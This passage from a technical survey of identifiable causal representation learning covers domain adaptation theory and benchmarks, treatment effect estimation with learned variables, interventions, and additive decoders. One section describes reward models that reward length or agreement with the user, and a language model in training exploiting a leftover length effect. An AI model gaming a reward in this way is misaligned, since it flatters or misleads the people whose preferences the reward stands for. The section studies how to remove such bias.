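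Li and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty with the invariant block by treating each combination of domain and label as a separate setting. In their four-block model, class meaning has the same distribution in every domain but changes with the label, so the derivation above covers it. Only the background changes with neither domain nor label, and it does not matter for prediction. The label depends on texture and class meaning, which the theorem recovers jointly when the block sizes match.

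The stated condition covers only the total number of domain-label combinations, but the proof also compares domains with the label held fixed, which requires at least one more labelled domain than there are style and texture factors combined. It also compares labels within one domain, which requires at least one more class than there are texture and meaning factors combined. Three labelled domains therefore allow at most two style and texture factors in total.

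In a simulation with two changing and two invariant factors, accuracy on the target domain was above 99% with five or more domains. With three domains, the minimum the theorem allows, accuracy averaged 87%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across runs. With two domains, it averaged 60%.

Unlike Kong and colleagues, they let the frequencies of the labels change between domains. They write the target distribution as

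p(x, y | target) = p(y | target) · ∫ p(x | z) · p(z | y, target) dz.

The term p(x | z) is the same in every domain. The method estimates p(y | target) from a classifier's predictions on the target data. The remaining term, p(z | y, target), is hard to estimate because texture can look different in the target and no labelled target examples show how. In practice, the method predicts labels for the target data and pulls each class's average representation in the target towards that class's average in the sources, giving more weight to classes with confident predictions. The identifiability theorem does not show that this step recovers the right distribution.

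### Causes and effects of the label

Even perfect recovery of everything relevant to the label can leave the target distribution undetermined. Suppose half of the fruit in the source domain is ripe, and 80% of ripe fruit and 20% of unripe fruit are red. In the target domain, 74% of the fruit is red. If ripening turns fruit red, hue is an effect of the label, and those percentages stay the same in the target. The share p of ripe fruit there then satisfies 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.74, so p = 0.9. But if the label records a packer's decision based on hue, hue is a cause of the label, and the packer's rule stays the same instead. The packer still labels 80% of red fruit and 20% of other fruit as ripe, so p = 0.8(0.74) + 0.2(0.26) = 0.644.

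| In the target domain | Hue is an effect | Hue is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fruit labelled ripe | 90% | 64% |
| Chance that a red fruit is ripe | 97% | 80% |
| Chance that a fruit that is not red is ripe | 69% | 20% |

Both columns have the same data, and hue is known exactly in each, but the correct predictions differ for fruit that is not red.

Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. They allow causal links among the factors and the label, any of which may change between domains. The factors needed to predict the label are its causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects, which they call spouses. These form the label's Markov blanket, and once we know them, the remaining factors add no information about it. In pictures of horses, for example, a saddle is an effect of the label,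 and a horse's head is a defining feature that they treat as a cause.

They first prove that the blanket is recoverable as one block. As the fruit example shows, this is enough only if the rule from blanket to label does not change. They therefore split it into three blocks, which lets them write the prediction in the target domain as

p(y | x) ∝ p(effects | y, spouses) · p(y | causes).

Each term can change separately, and invertible maps within the three blocks leave the result unchanged. Applying such a map to the effects multiplies their density by a factor that does not depend on y, so the factor cancels when we normalise the probabilities.

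The guarantee needs strong assumptions:

- The joint distribution must vary enough across domains. With n factors, this takes 2n + 1 domains plus one for each link in the network of direct dependencies.
- The distribution must also vary enough between labels, and every dependence that the causal graph implies must show up in the data. The learner picks the model with the fewest links.
- Some factors are linked both to another factor and to all of that factor's other neighbours. Such close neighbours must belong to the same group, for example both to the causes, because otherwise they can mix.
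- In each class, the distribution of the effects given the spouses may change between domains only through a few parameters, and there must be enough source domains to learn how.
- The distributions of the effects for different classes must be linearly independent, so that the unlabelled target data can reveal the proportions in which the classes are mixed.

Under the last two assumptions, a model that matches the target distribution of the effects given the causes and spouses also has the correct label probabilities. In the fruit example, this is the step from 74% red to 90% ripe. The theorem for the three blocks guarantees that a suitable division of the learned factors exists. But the network of dependencies has no arrows, so we can't tell from it alone which group contains the causes.

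### Results on benchmarks

All three teams tested their methods on Office-Home, with about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 classes, and on PACS, with 9,991 images in seven classes. Each collection has four domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. In each test, one domain is the unlabelled target and the other three are labelled sources. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the four choices of target.

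| Method | Office-Home | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the sources only | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Kong and colleagues | 76.2 | 93.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 77.8 | 93.9 |
| Ng and colleagues | 77.3 | 93.7 |

The most general theory did not give the highest accuracy. Ng and colleagues left the method of Li and colleagues out of their comparison. On the harder DomainNet collection, Li and colleagues' method reached 53.0% accuracy, compared with 47.5% for Kong and colleagues' method and 40.6% without adaptation. For DomainNet, Li and colleagues also added an attention module and an extra loss that aligns the domains, so recovering the factors is only one possible reason for the gain.

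These experiments don't meet the conditions of the theorems. Kong and colleagues used four changing factors, which would require nine domains, but the collections have only four. Even their smallest setting, with two changing factors, would require five. The theorem in Ng and colleagues requires more than four domains for two or more factors. All three methods also work on features from a pretrained network, so the mixing function in the theory produces those features rather than pixels.

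The theory's contribution to accuracy is hard to isolate. When Kong and colleagues trained only a classifier, accuracy on PACS was 82.1%. Adding a loss that rewards confident predictions on the target images raised it to 92.0%, and then adding the autoencoder meant to recover the factors raised it to 93.5%. On Office-Home, the confidence loss added 8.6 points and the autoencoder added 0.4. When Ng and colleagues removed their autoencoder losses, accuracy on Office-Home fell by 1.4 points.

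### Removing bias from reward models

To train a language model on human feedback, developers usually first train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward models often learn shortcuts, such as giving higher scores to longer answers or answers that agree with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats these shortcuts like the changing factors in domain adaptation.

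An observed variable such as response length replaces the domain. Factors that depend on length are treated as spurious, and the block to recover is the largest set of factors independent of length. The learner trains the reward model on this recovered block alone. The theorem allows causal links among the factors. It requires as few as two values of the observed variable, because the proof does not need element-wise recovery of the spurious factors, which Kong and colleagues relied on.

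If human preferences depend only on the recovered block, the reward model loses nothing by using only that block. But thorough answers tend to be long, and because of this dependence on length, the method would discard thoroughness along with padding.

The theorem also uses the same condition on variation as the work on domains, so it is open to the same kind of rotation. If accuracy and clarity are independent standard Gaussians at every length, an encoder could rotate the pair by an angle that grows with length. The reward would then show no length bias across a set of responses, but it would still change if only the length of a response changed, and a language model in training could exploit this. Ng and colleagues aim for a reward that doesn't change when only the length does, which requires recovering the block and not just independence from length.

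When nobody can name the shortcut in advance, they propose using many annotators. Each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the factors, plus noise, so annotators correspond to the tasks in the linear recovery results. If the annotators' weights vary enough to span all the factors, the representation is determined up to a linear transformation. A sparsity constraint then isolates the factors that all annotators use. For example, if one annotator relies on factors 1 to 4 and another on factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4.

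The shared block is the right one if every annotator cares about every legitimate factor and no shortcut influences every annotator. Sycophancy is a hard case for the second condition, since most people may like being agreed with. The block would then include agreement as though it were a legitimate reason for preferring an answer.

### Predicting the effects of unseen interventions

So far we have assumed access to target data, at least without labels. A harder task is to predict what happens under an intervention nobody has tried, such as a higher dose of a drug. Saengkyongam and colleagues study this task, which they call intervention extrapolation, and rely on affine recovery, ẑ = Az + b. A small example shows why block recovery is not enough.

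Suppose a dose a shifts a single factor, z = a + v, where the noise v is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. We have data for doses 0 and 1 and want to predict the outcome at dose 2. If ẑ = 3z + 1, the average of ẑ is 1 at dose 0 and 4 at dose 1. A straight line through these points gives 7 at dose 2, which is correct. The noise around the line also has the same distribution at every dose, so we can predict the whole distribution of ẑ.

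Now suppose ẑ = z + z³, which is a valid element-wise recovery. The average of ẑ at dose a is a³ + 4a, which is 0 at dose 0 and 5 at dose 1. A straight line through these two points gives 10 at dose 2, but the true average is 16. Without knowing h, we cannot tell how to extend the curve. But if the training data include several doses, we can require the average of ẑ to be a linear function of the dose. This rules out z + z³ and is one way to obtain the affine map.

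Affine recovery is enough to predict an intervention's effect on the factors. Predicting an outcome also requires the rule from ẑ to the outcome, which the learner can estimate only at values of ẑ that occur in training. To predict the outcome at dose 2, either the training noise must be wide enough to produce some of the values of ẑ typical of that dose, or the rule must have a form that can be extended beyond the training values, such as a straight line.

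Combinations of interventions raise the same issue. Suppose two gene perturbations each shift z from 0 to 1 and together shift it to 2. In an affine representation, the two shifts add. If instead ẑ = z + z³, each perturbation alone moves ẑ by 2, but both together move it by 10 rather than 4.

### Single-cell perturbations

*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* tests this kind of combination on real cells. The main data set has about 284 perturbation conditions and measures about 19,000 genes in each cell. Most of the variation between cells is unrelated to the perturbations. The study's model, PerturbedVAE, is a variational autoencoder whose invariant block is meant to hold this background variation.

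Its theorem recovers the factors that respond to perturbations up to order and scale, which is enough for the arithmetic above. But it assumes a restrictive model, in which the factors are Gaussian and influence one another linearly. With d responding factors, it also requires a reference condition and 2d perturbations. For each factor, at least one perturbation must cut it off from its causes.

A further assumption is that the invariant block takes identical values in perturbed and unperturbed cells. To encourage this, the training loss compares each perturbed cell with an unperturbed one drawn from the control group. The two cells have different backgrounds, so if their learned blocks agreed exactly, the block would have to be constant and could not recover the background. The reconstruction loss works against this outcome. In simulations, the comparison raised R² for the invariant block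 from 0.66 to 0.97.

The study also used linear probes to measure how well different representations reveal which perturbation a cell received. Three large models pretrained on single-cell data, UCE, scFoundation and Geneformer, did worse than principal component analysis of the raw measurements. The study takes this only as a sign that the information is less accessible. As the two rings show, poor performance with a linear probe does not establish that the information is missing.

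In the main test, models trained on single-gene perturbations predicted the effects of 112 double-gene perturbations. The average error per cell was 0.447 for PerturbedVAE, 0.489 for a nearest-neighbour method, and between 0.498 and 0.613 for four pretrained models. R² was above 0.94 for all of these methods, but it is a poor measure of how well they predicted the perturbations because the background dominates the data.

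An even simpler baseline, which adds the effects of the two single perturbations directly in the measured gene expression, had a slightly lower error than PerturbedVAE in the same test (0.442 compared with 0.449), although its R² for individual cells was negative. The study concludes that many double perturbations in this data set have nearly additive effects. If so, the measurements already behave like an affine representation of the factors, and a learned representation has little room to improve the extrapolation.

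The theorem also doesn't cover predicting the effect of a double perturbation, which is the step that matters most here. It concerns the perturbations in the training data, each encoded as a vector with a single 1. A double perturbation is encoded as a vector with two 1s, which does not appear in the training data. The form of the network determines how it combines the two effects, so even when the factors are known exactly, a correct prediction depends on an assumption about how perturbations combine.

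## Which causal questions can be answered from a recovered block?

Accurate predictions are not enough to estimate the effect of an action. Patients who take a drug may stay in hospital longer than others because doctors give it mainly to severe cases. Severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If severity is visible only in a scan, researchers need an encoder to extract it, and the encoder may return it in unknown units or mixed with other variables. How much this hinders estimating a causal effect depends on whether the hidden variable is a confounder, the treatment or the outcome.

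### A treatment effect with one hidden confounder

Suppose that half of all patients have a mild case (W = 0) and half have a severe one (W = 1). Doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, and T = 1 marks a treated patient. The stay in hospital, in days above some minimum, is

Y = T + 2W,

so the drug adds one day for everyone. The average treatment effect is E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)], where do(T = t) means that every patient receives treatment t, whatever the doctors would have chosen. Here it is 1.

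Among treated patients, 80% are severe cases, so their average stay is 1 + 2(0.8) = 2.6 days. Among untreated patients, 20% are severe cases, so their average stay is 2(0.2) = 0.4 days. The unadjusted difference is 2.2 days, more than twice the true effect of 1 day.

Adjustment removes this bias by comparing treated and untreated patients with the same W and averaging over all patients:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = E_W[E(Y | W, T = t)].

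Mild cases stay 1 day with the drug and 0 without it, and severe cases stay 3 days with it and 2 without it. The difference is 1 day in both groups, so the average difference is also 1 day. The formula requires that W accounts for all the confounding and that every level of W includes both treated and untreated patients.

Suppose the encoder outputs Ŵ = 7 for mild cases and Ŵ = −3 for severe ones. These values are arbitrary, but they split the patients into the same two groups, so adjusting for Ŵ also gives 1.

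### Causal validity

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, treat a learned block as a measurement of the hidden variables. They call the block causally valid for an estimand if it can replace the true variables in the estimand's formula without changing the result. A block can therefore be valid for some causal questions but not others.

Adjusting for confounders W still works if the encoder recovers them only up to an invertible map h, for the same reason as in prediction. Fixing Ŵ = h(W) also fixes W, so neither average in the adjustment formula changes. W can also be a block of several variables, such as age and severity. If the encoder outputs their sum and the severity, each pair of outputs still corresponds to one age and one severity. Block recovery is therefore enough, even if the confounders stay entangled with one another.

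The learned block must also exclude certain variables. Suppose the drug lengthens the stay only by causing fever, M, so that Y = M + 2W. Fever occurs in 90% of treated and 10% of untreated patients, so the true effect is 0.8 days. If the learned block contains fever as well as severity, adjustment compares treated and untreated patients who match on both. Their stays are equal, so the estimated effect is 0.

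A causal formula can be valid even when a particular way of computing it gives the wrong answer. Yao and colleagues simulated a linear system and adjusted for the learned confounder by linear regression, which is not invariant to all invertible transformations, although they describe it as such. In part of their system, W is a standard Gaussian, T is W plus noise, and Y is T + W plus noise, with all noise of variance 1. The true effect of T on Y is 1. Regressing Y on T alone gives 1.5, and adding W to the regression gives 1. Replacing W with W³, an invertible transformation of it, gives 1.29, because no multiple of W³ fully accounts for the influence of W. A flexible regression would solve the problem.

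Their simulation also tested what happens when the block is wrong, comparing a well-trained encoder with one trained for only 51 steps and with a corrupted version that mixed in two variables that the outcome influences. The bias in the estimated effect rose with the T-MEX score, which counts unwanted dependencies.

### Instruments

Some confounders leave no trace in any data. An instrument can get around them. It is a variable that influences the treatment, is independent of the hidden confounders U, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. A hospital's stock of the drug might qualify, and a photograph of its shelves might reveal it. If Y = βT + g(U, ε), where ε is noise, the instrument I gives the effect as

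β = Cov(Y, I) / Cov(T, I).

If I is independent of U, so is h(I). Hence Cov(Y, h(I)) = β·Cov(T, h(I)), and the ratio of the two covariances is still β as long as h(I) correlates with the treatment T. The estimate may be noisier than one that uses I itself. For example, if I is Gaussian, T depends on it linearly, and the encoder returns I³, the estimate is about as noisy as one that uses I with 40% less data.

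The formula assumes the same effect β for everyone. When effects differ, relabelling can change the ratio and even its sign. Suppose the stock is low, medium or high with equal chance. A rise from low to medium leads some patients to take the drug, which adds 1 day to their stay. A rise from medium to high leads an equally large group to take it, which adds 3 days to theirs. If low, medium and high are coded 0, 1 and 2, the ratio is 2, the average effect for the two groups. With the codes 0, 1 and 10 it is 2.27, and with 0, 10 and 1 it is −4.33. Replacing each code by the share of patients who take the drug at that code gives 2 again, because this share does not depend on the labels. Yao and colleagues prove their result for a single continuous instrument, not for discrete ones.

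### Hidden treatments and outcomes

Suppose the length of stay, Y, is hidden and the encoder recovers it as Y³. If the drug lengthens the stay from 0 to 1 in mild cases and from 2 to 3 in severe ones, the recovered values rise from 0 to 1 and from 8 to 27. The average effect then appears to be 10, the mean of 1 and 19, when the true effect is 1. The sign can also change. If the drug raised Y from 0 to 2 in mild cases and lowered it from 3 to 2 in severe ones, the average effect would be +0.5 for Y and −5.5 for Y³.

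A hidden treatment causes the same difficulty. Yao and colleagues consider an outcome Y equal to a·T plus noise, where the encoder returns α₁T and α₂Y. The estimated effect is then a·α₂/α₁, which can be any non-zero number. So recovery up to order and scale, usually the strongest guarantee that identifiability theorems offer, is too weak to determine the effect. A treatment with only two values is an exception, because an invertible map can at most swap their labels, and one patient known to have received the treatment is enough to identify them.

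A researcher can still test whether the drug changes the outcome's distribution, because a drug with no effect at all on Y has none on Y³. Yao and colleagues also point to the mutual information between treatment and outcome. If a trial assigned the drug by coin flip in the worked example, the outcome would reveal the treatment exactly, since T = 1 gives only 1 or 3 days and T = 0 only 0 or 2. The mutual information would be one bit for both Y and Y³. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, though, and would still be one bit if the drug added a minute instead of a day.

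To find the size of the effect, researchers need some outcomes in their real units. If they know how long a few patients actually stayed, they can plot those stays against the encoder's output and estimate the curve that connects the two.

### Relabelling that differs between treatment groups

So far h has been the same for every patient. Suppose instead that the encoder swaps the labels only in the treated group, so that Ŵ = 0 means a mild case among untreated patients and a severe case among treated patients.

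| | Untreated stay | Treated stay | Difference | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ŵ = 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 80% |
| Ŵ = 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 20% |

Adjusting for Ŵ gives 0.8(3) + 0.2(−1) = 2.2, the same as no adjustment, because Ŵ is 0 for 80% of the patients in each group and is therefore independent of the treatment. The encoder has still recovered W up to an invertible map within each group.

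This can happen if a theorem applies to each treatment group separately, as in *Intact-VAE* (Wu and Fukumizu, 2021). Its variational autoencoder learns a hidden variable from a patient's covariates (recorded characteristics), treatment and outcome, and its decoder predicts the outcome from the hidden variable and the treatment. If the hidden variable consists of n numbers and there are at least 2n + 1 sufficiently different covariate values, the model determines each number up to a scale and shift within a treatment group. These conditions alone don't ensure that the scale and shift are the same in both groups.

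To force this, Wu and Fukumizu give the hidden variable the same prior distribution in both groups for any given covariates. This assumption also restricts the true model, because their proof requires that model to belong to the family that the autoencoder can fit. The true hidden variable must therefore be independent of the treatment once the covariates are known, which means the covariates already account for all the confounding. In the worked example, which has no covariates, the true W violates the assumption while the swapped version satisfies it. Wu and Fukumizu also give a more general condition that is necessary and sufficient for a common scale and shift, but they call it challenging to verify with data.

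One test of Intact-VAE used the social network Pokec, with simulated treatments and outcomes. The confounder was a user's age, district or joining date, and was not an input to Intact-VAE. The true effect was 1. Unadjusted estimates were between 4.0 and 4.5, and those from Intact-VAE were between 1.7 and 2.1. The test suits the assumption, because a user's other attributes and position in the network nearly determine the confounder.

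A simpler safeguard is an encoder that receives only the scan and applies the same function to every scan. Another is to observe an additional variable that depends on the confounder in the same way in both groups. Suppose severe cases run a higher temperature whether or not they are treated. The swap would then give treated patients with Ŵ = 0 a high temperature and untreated patients with Ŵ = 0 a normal one, and a model that predicts temperature from Ŵ in the same way for both groups could not fit the data.

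*Long-Term Individual Causal Effect Estimation via Identifiable Latent Representation Learning* (Cai, Wan and colleagues, 2025) combines a short experiment, which never observes the long-term outcome, with long-term records in which hidden confounders influence the treatment. In its example, a ride-hailing company has records from several cities and wants to know how drivers' income affects whether they stay, but household expenses are hidden. If the confounders are independent of one another within each city and the cities differ enough, 11 cities suffice to recover up to five confounders separately. Adjusting for them then identifies the long-term effect, although adjustment would also work if they were recovered only as an entangled block.

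Estimation was less successful than the theorem might suggest. In a simulation with two confounders, each had a correlation of about 0.80 with its learned version. In another simulation, the squared error of the estimated average effect rose from 0.04 under the weakest confounding to 15.0 under the strongest. The nine competing methods had larger errors under the strongest confounding, but the best of them was close, at 18.8.

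### Representations that lose information about confounders

Even when researchers observe all the confounders, they often compress the covariates into a few numbers to make estimates from small samples less noisy. In *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) distinguish two kinds of damage this can do. Some compression only makes the effects less individual, so the analyst learns the correct average effect for a group of patients but not the effect for each type of patient within it. Other compression discards information about confounders, which biases the estimates however much data there are.

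Discarding noise or instruments does no harm. To estimate the average effect, researchers can discard much more, because adjusting for one number, the probability of treatment given the confounders, is enough. Recovering the block is therefore sufficient for adjustment but not necessary.

Many methods also train the representation to have a similar distribution in the treated and untreated groups, which they call balancing. As in domain adaptation, a strong balancing penalty tends to discard whatever differs between the groups, including the confounders. The swapped label in the worked example is perfectly balanced but useless for adjustment. The theory behind these methods assumes an invertible representation, but Melnychuk and colleagues note that most of the methods do not enforce invertibility.

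Their remedy is to bound the bias. Suppose the representation merges mild and severe cases into one group, in which half of the patients receive the drug. To undo the confounding, an analyst would weight each treated patient by 0.5 divided by that patient's true probability of treatment. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for severe cases and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for mild ones. The representation does not show which patients are which, but the covariates reveal the range of the weights. The bounds come from the most extreme ways of assigning weights in this range:

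1. The weights must average 1, so at most 20% of the treated patients can have weight 2.5 while the rest have 0.625.
2. Giving the large weight to the shortest stays yields the lowest possible average under treatment, 2.5(0.2)(1) + 0.625(0.8)(3) = 2. Giving it to the longest stays yields the highest, 2.75.
3. The same steps for untreated patients give an average between 0.25 and 1.
4. The effect therefore lies between 2 − 1 = 1 and 2.75 − 0.25 = 2.5.

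The true effect, 1, is at the lower edge of this interval, and the biased estimate, 2.2, is inside it. The interval excludes zero, so the analyst can still conclude that the drug lengthens the stay. Melnychuk and colleagues borrow this technique from sensitivity analysis, where researchers must guess the strength of hidden confounding. Here the analyst can estimate it, because the confounders lost by the representation are still in the data. The bounds widen if the representation loses information about instruments, even though this loss causes no bias.

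The bounds were tested on treatment decisions. A policy treats a patient if the whole interval is above zero, withholds treatment if it is all below zero, and otherwise defers the decision. With two covariates compressed into one number, ten existing methods chose wrongly for 30 to 36% of patients. Using the bounds cut the error rate by 1 to 15 percentage points among the decisions not deferred. With two numbers, a network trained to be invertible had the lowest error rate, 5.6%, and the bounds barely changed it, as expected if the network had lost no information. On a benchmark with 25 covariates, the bounds worsened the results in 5 of 50 settings, 4 of them for the same heavily balanced method. The comparison favours the bounds somewhat, because deferring hard cases lowers the error rate on the others.

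### What interventions recover

Interventions on the hidden variables also provide information. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. A variable's ancestors are its direct and indirect causes, and its mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. A soft intervention changes a variable's mechanism but may leave the variable dependent on its causes. A hard, or perfect, intervention gives the variable a new distribution that does not depend on its causes. In either case, the learner sees only the resulting observations x, such as images from each experiment.

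If z1 causes z2, soft interventions cannot distinguish z2 from z1 + z2 (see the discussion of invariances). A hard intervention on z2 makes z2 independent of z1 but leaves z1 + z2 dependent on z1, so the learner can reject the mixture.

Varici and colleagues prove the following guarantees, with interventions on one variable at a time and without knowledge of which variable each one targets.

| Mixing function | Interventions on each variable | Variables recovered | Graph recovered |
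|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One soft | Each mixed linearly with its ancestors | Which variables are ancestors of which |
| Linear, with sufficiently nonlinear mechanisms | One soft | Each mixed only with causes that "surround" it | All arrows |
| Linear | One hard | Each up to order and scale | All arrows |
| General | Two hard, plus data without interventions | Each up to order and an invertible function | All arrows |

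A variable A surrounds another variable B if A directly causes both B and everything B directly causes. In the chain z1 → z2 → z3, z2 surrounds z3, but z1 does not surround z2 because z1 has no arrow to z3. With sufficiently nonlinear mechanisms, soft interventions therefore recover z1 and z2 separately, while the learned z3 may mix z3 with z2.

The graph in the first row is coarser than a full causal graph. In the same chain, a learner that recovers z3 + z1 in place of z3 finds an apparent direct arrow from z1 to z3. Each variable has the same ancestors with or without this arrow, so the data determine the ancestors but not the arrow.

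In the last row, two hard interventions on the same variable are enough to isolate it. Let a and b be two such interventions on z2, which give it the densities q_a and q_b. The densities of x in the two experiments satisfy

log [p_a(x)/p_b(x)] = log [q_a(z2)/q_b(z2)],

because the mechanisms of all other variables cancel, and so does the factor for the change of variables. In the learned model, the same ratio must depend on ẑ2 alone. If another learned variable could change z2 while ẑ2 stayed fixed, the right side would change and the left side would not. Hence z2 depends only on ẑ2, provided that the ratio is not flat in z2. Varici and colleagues work with the gradients of these log densities, called scores, and look for the encoder that makes the score differences as sparse as possible. Unlike earlier work, their method does not need to know which two experiments target the same variable.

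Varici and colleagues cite proofs that three of these results are the best possible without further assumptions. For general mixing functions, element-wise recovery is the best achievable, because hard interventions stay hard when z2 is replaced by an invertible function of itself, and the mixing function can undo the replacement. For linear mixing, hard interventions recover the latent variables at best up to order and scale, and soft interventions at best up to mixing with ancestors.

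Even with hard interventions on every hidden variable, we can learn from the data that z1 causes z2 but not how large the effect is, because neither variable has fixed units.

Recovery up to ancestors can still be enough for adjustment. If a set of hidden variables includes all the ancestors of its members, the learned version of each member depends only on variables in the set. The linear map from the true variables to the learned ones is also invertible, so the learner has recovered the set as a block. If the set is a valid adjustment set for an observed treatment and outcome, the learned block can replace it.

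Some causal questions need no representation. If one experiment intervenes on z1 and another on z2, each changes one mechanism, so the density under both interventions together is

p₁₂(x) = p₁(x)·p₂(x) / p₀(x),

where p₀ is the density without interventions. Every term on the right concerns observed data. Varici and colleagues use the equivalent equation for scores to extrapolate to unseen combinations. The difficulty moves to estimating these densities or scores, which is hard for images.

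### Treatment effects from videos of ants

The real-world tests of these ideas use ISTAnt, a set of 44 video recordings of ants in groups of three. Biologists exposed some ants to a chemical to test whether it changed how often the ants groomed one another. They assigned the treatment at random, so there are no confounders to recover. The outcome is the hidden variable, because grooming is visible only in the video and people labelled only some of the recordings. A block known up to an invertible map would not give the effect size, so researchers train a classifier on the labelled frames and apply it to the rest.

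A classifier with high accuracy can still give a bad estimate of a treatment effect. Suppose treated ants groom in 30% of frames and untreated ants in 20%. A classifier whose only errors are missing a third of the grooming among treated ants and wrongly detecting it in an eighth of the frames without grooming among untreated ants is 90% accurate in both groups. Its estimated grooming rates are 20% for treated ants and 30% for untreated ants, which reverses the effect.

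In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao and colleagues tried to prevent such errors with V-REx, an existing method that penalises differences in prediction error between videos. With many videos unlabelled, ordinary training gave a bias of 100% of the true effect. At its best strength, the penalty reduced the average bias to 20%. Accuracy rose and then fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the result depends on choosing the strength well. A small validation set was a reasonable but imperfect guide to that choice.

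In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers on the features of DINOv2, a pretrained image network, and kept those that were more than 80% accurate. They then tested whether each classifier's prediction depended on the treatment once the true behaviour was known. Classifiers whose predictions did depend on it had a significantly larger average bias in the estimated effect (p = 0.005).

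A classifier can pass the test and still bias the estimated effect. If its false positive and false negative rates are both 10% in each group, its errors do not depend on the treatment, but the measured grooming rates are 34% and 26%. The estimated effect is then 8 percentage points instead of 10. Researchers who know the error rates can correct the estimate by dividing it by 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

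Both studies support checking how a classifier's errors relate to the treatment. They provide little evidence about the practical value of identifiability theorems, because human labels supplied the units of the outcome and V-REx came without such a theorem. The creators of ISTAnt could not directly apply existing methods for multiple views or interventions, because the methods' assumptions did not match the experiment.

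## Can recovered blocks be edited, recombined and transferred?

We can edit a photograph by changing one block of its learned representation, keeping the other blocks fixed and decoding the result into pixels. The decoder is a learned function f̂ that maps representations to observations. Recovering the blocks does not determine what the decoder outputs for combinations of block values that never occurred in training. The decoder could reproduce every training photograph exactly and output noise for the unseen combinations.

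### Additive decoders

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study images that are sums of parts. A decoder is additive if

f(z) = Σ_B f_B(z_B),

where the sum runs over the blocks and f_B turns block B into an image of its own. Photographs of a red and a blue ball on a black background have this form as long as neither ball hides the other. One part shows the red ball, the other shows the blue ball, and adding the pixel values gives the photograph. The position and hue of a single object don't have this form, because which pixels change with the hue depends on where the object is. They have to share a block, so additivity can separate objects from one another but not the properties of one object.

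Lachapelle and colleagues prove that an autoencoder recovers the blocks, up to their order and an invertible map within each block, if it reconstructs the training images perfectly and the true decoder f and learned decoder f̂ are both additive. The learner needs no labels or paired views, and the factors may depend on one another, but it must be given the number of factors and their division into blocks. The proof treats the true factors z as a function of the learned factors ẑ, with f̂(ẑ) = f(z).

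1. Take ẑj and ẑk from different learned blocks. Since f̂ is a sum of functions of single blocks, its second derivative with respect to ẑj and ẑk is zero.
2. The same derivative of f(z) must also be zero. By the chain rule, this gives

   Σᵢ (∂f/∂zᵢ) · ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑj∂ẑk + Σᵢₗ (∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zₗ) · (∂zᵢ/∂ẑj)(∂zₗ/∂ẑk) = 0,

   where the second sum covers only pairs of factors in the same true block, because f is additive.
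3. Each derivative of f is a long vector with one entry per pixel value. If these vectors are linearly independent, all their coefficients are zero.
4. The coefficient of ∂²f/∂zᵢ² is (∂zᵢ/∂ẑj)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑk), so zᵢ cannot depend on two learned blocks at once. In the same way, the mixed derivatives force all the factors in a true block to depend on the same learned block.
5. Both representations have the same number of factors and the same block sizes, and the map between them is invertible, so the true and learned blocks pair off one to one.

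Step 3 is the main assumption, which Lachapelle and colleagues call sufficient nonlinearity. For two balls that move in two dimensions, the decoder has four first derivatives and six second derivatives within blocks, so an image needs at least 10 pixel values. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288. The assumption fails for a linear decoder because its second derivatives are all zero, and any invertible matrix can then mix the blocks. Lachapelle and colleagues checked the assumption numerically for smooth images of two balls moving up and down. On a scale where 0 means that the derivative vectors are dependent and 1 means that they are perpendicular, the lowest value was about 0.97.

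The argument applies at each point separately, so the pairing of blocks could differ between regions of the factor space. If the training images showed only both balls low or both balls high, the first learned block could follow the red ball in the low images and the blue ball in the high ones. The full theorem excludes this by requiring a continuous path through the training data between any two factor values. It also requires each f_B to give different images for different values of its block. Two identical balls violate the assumptions because swapping them leaves the photograph unchanged.

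### New combinations of familiar values

Under these conditions, each learned part equals a true part up to a constant image:

f̂_B(ẑ_B) = f_B(z_B) + c_B,

once we number the learned blocks to match the true ones. The constant images c_B add up to zero. The equation holds for every value that block B took in training, whatever the other blocks were doing at the time. We can therefore take the red ball's block from one photograph and the blue ball's block from another, and the decoder will render the combination correctly even if no training image contained it.

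Lachapelle and colleagues tested this with images of two balls that could only move up and down. No training image showed both balls in the upper half. In two other data sets the balls also moved sideways. In one, the balls moved independently, and in the other, the second ball's position depended on the first's. The table gives average recovery scores over ten runs, where 100 is perfect.

| Test | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
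|---|---|---|
| Heights, combinations seen in training | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Heights, both balls high | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Positions, independent balls | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Positions, dependent balls | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training images well, so the difference would not have shown up in reconstruction error alone. The additive decoder usually drew both balls high correctly, while the ordinary one failed to even in its best run. Most of the additive decoder's shortfall came from a few poor random initialisations. When the training data fell into two disconnected regions, the additive decoder's score dropped to 69.5, although a typical run still kept the balls in separate blocks and could draw both high.

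A new combination of blocks may be rendered correctly and still show an impossible scene. For example, if one training image has ball A at position 1 and ball B at position 2, and another has them swapped, recombination can put both balls at the same position.

### Encoders, occlusion and interacting objects

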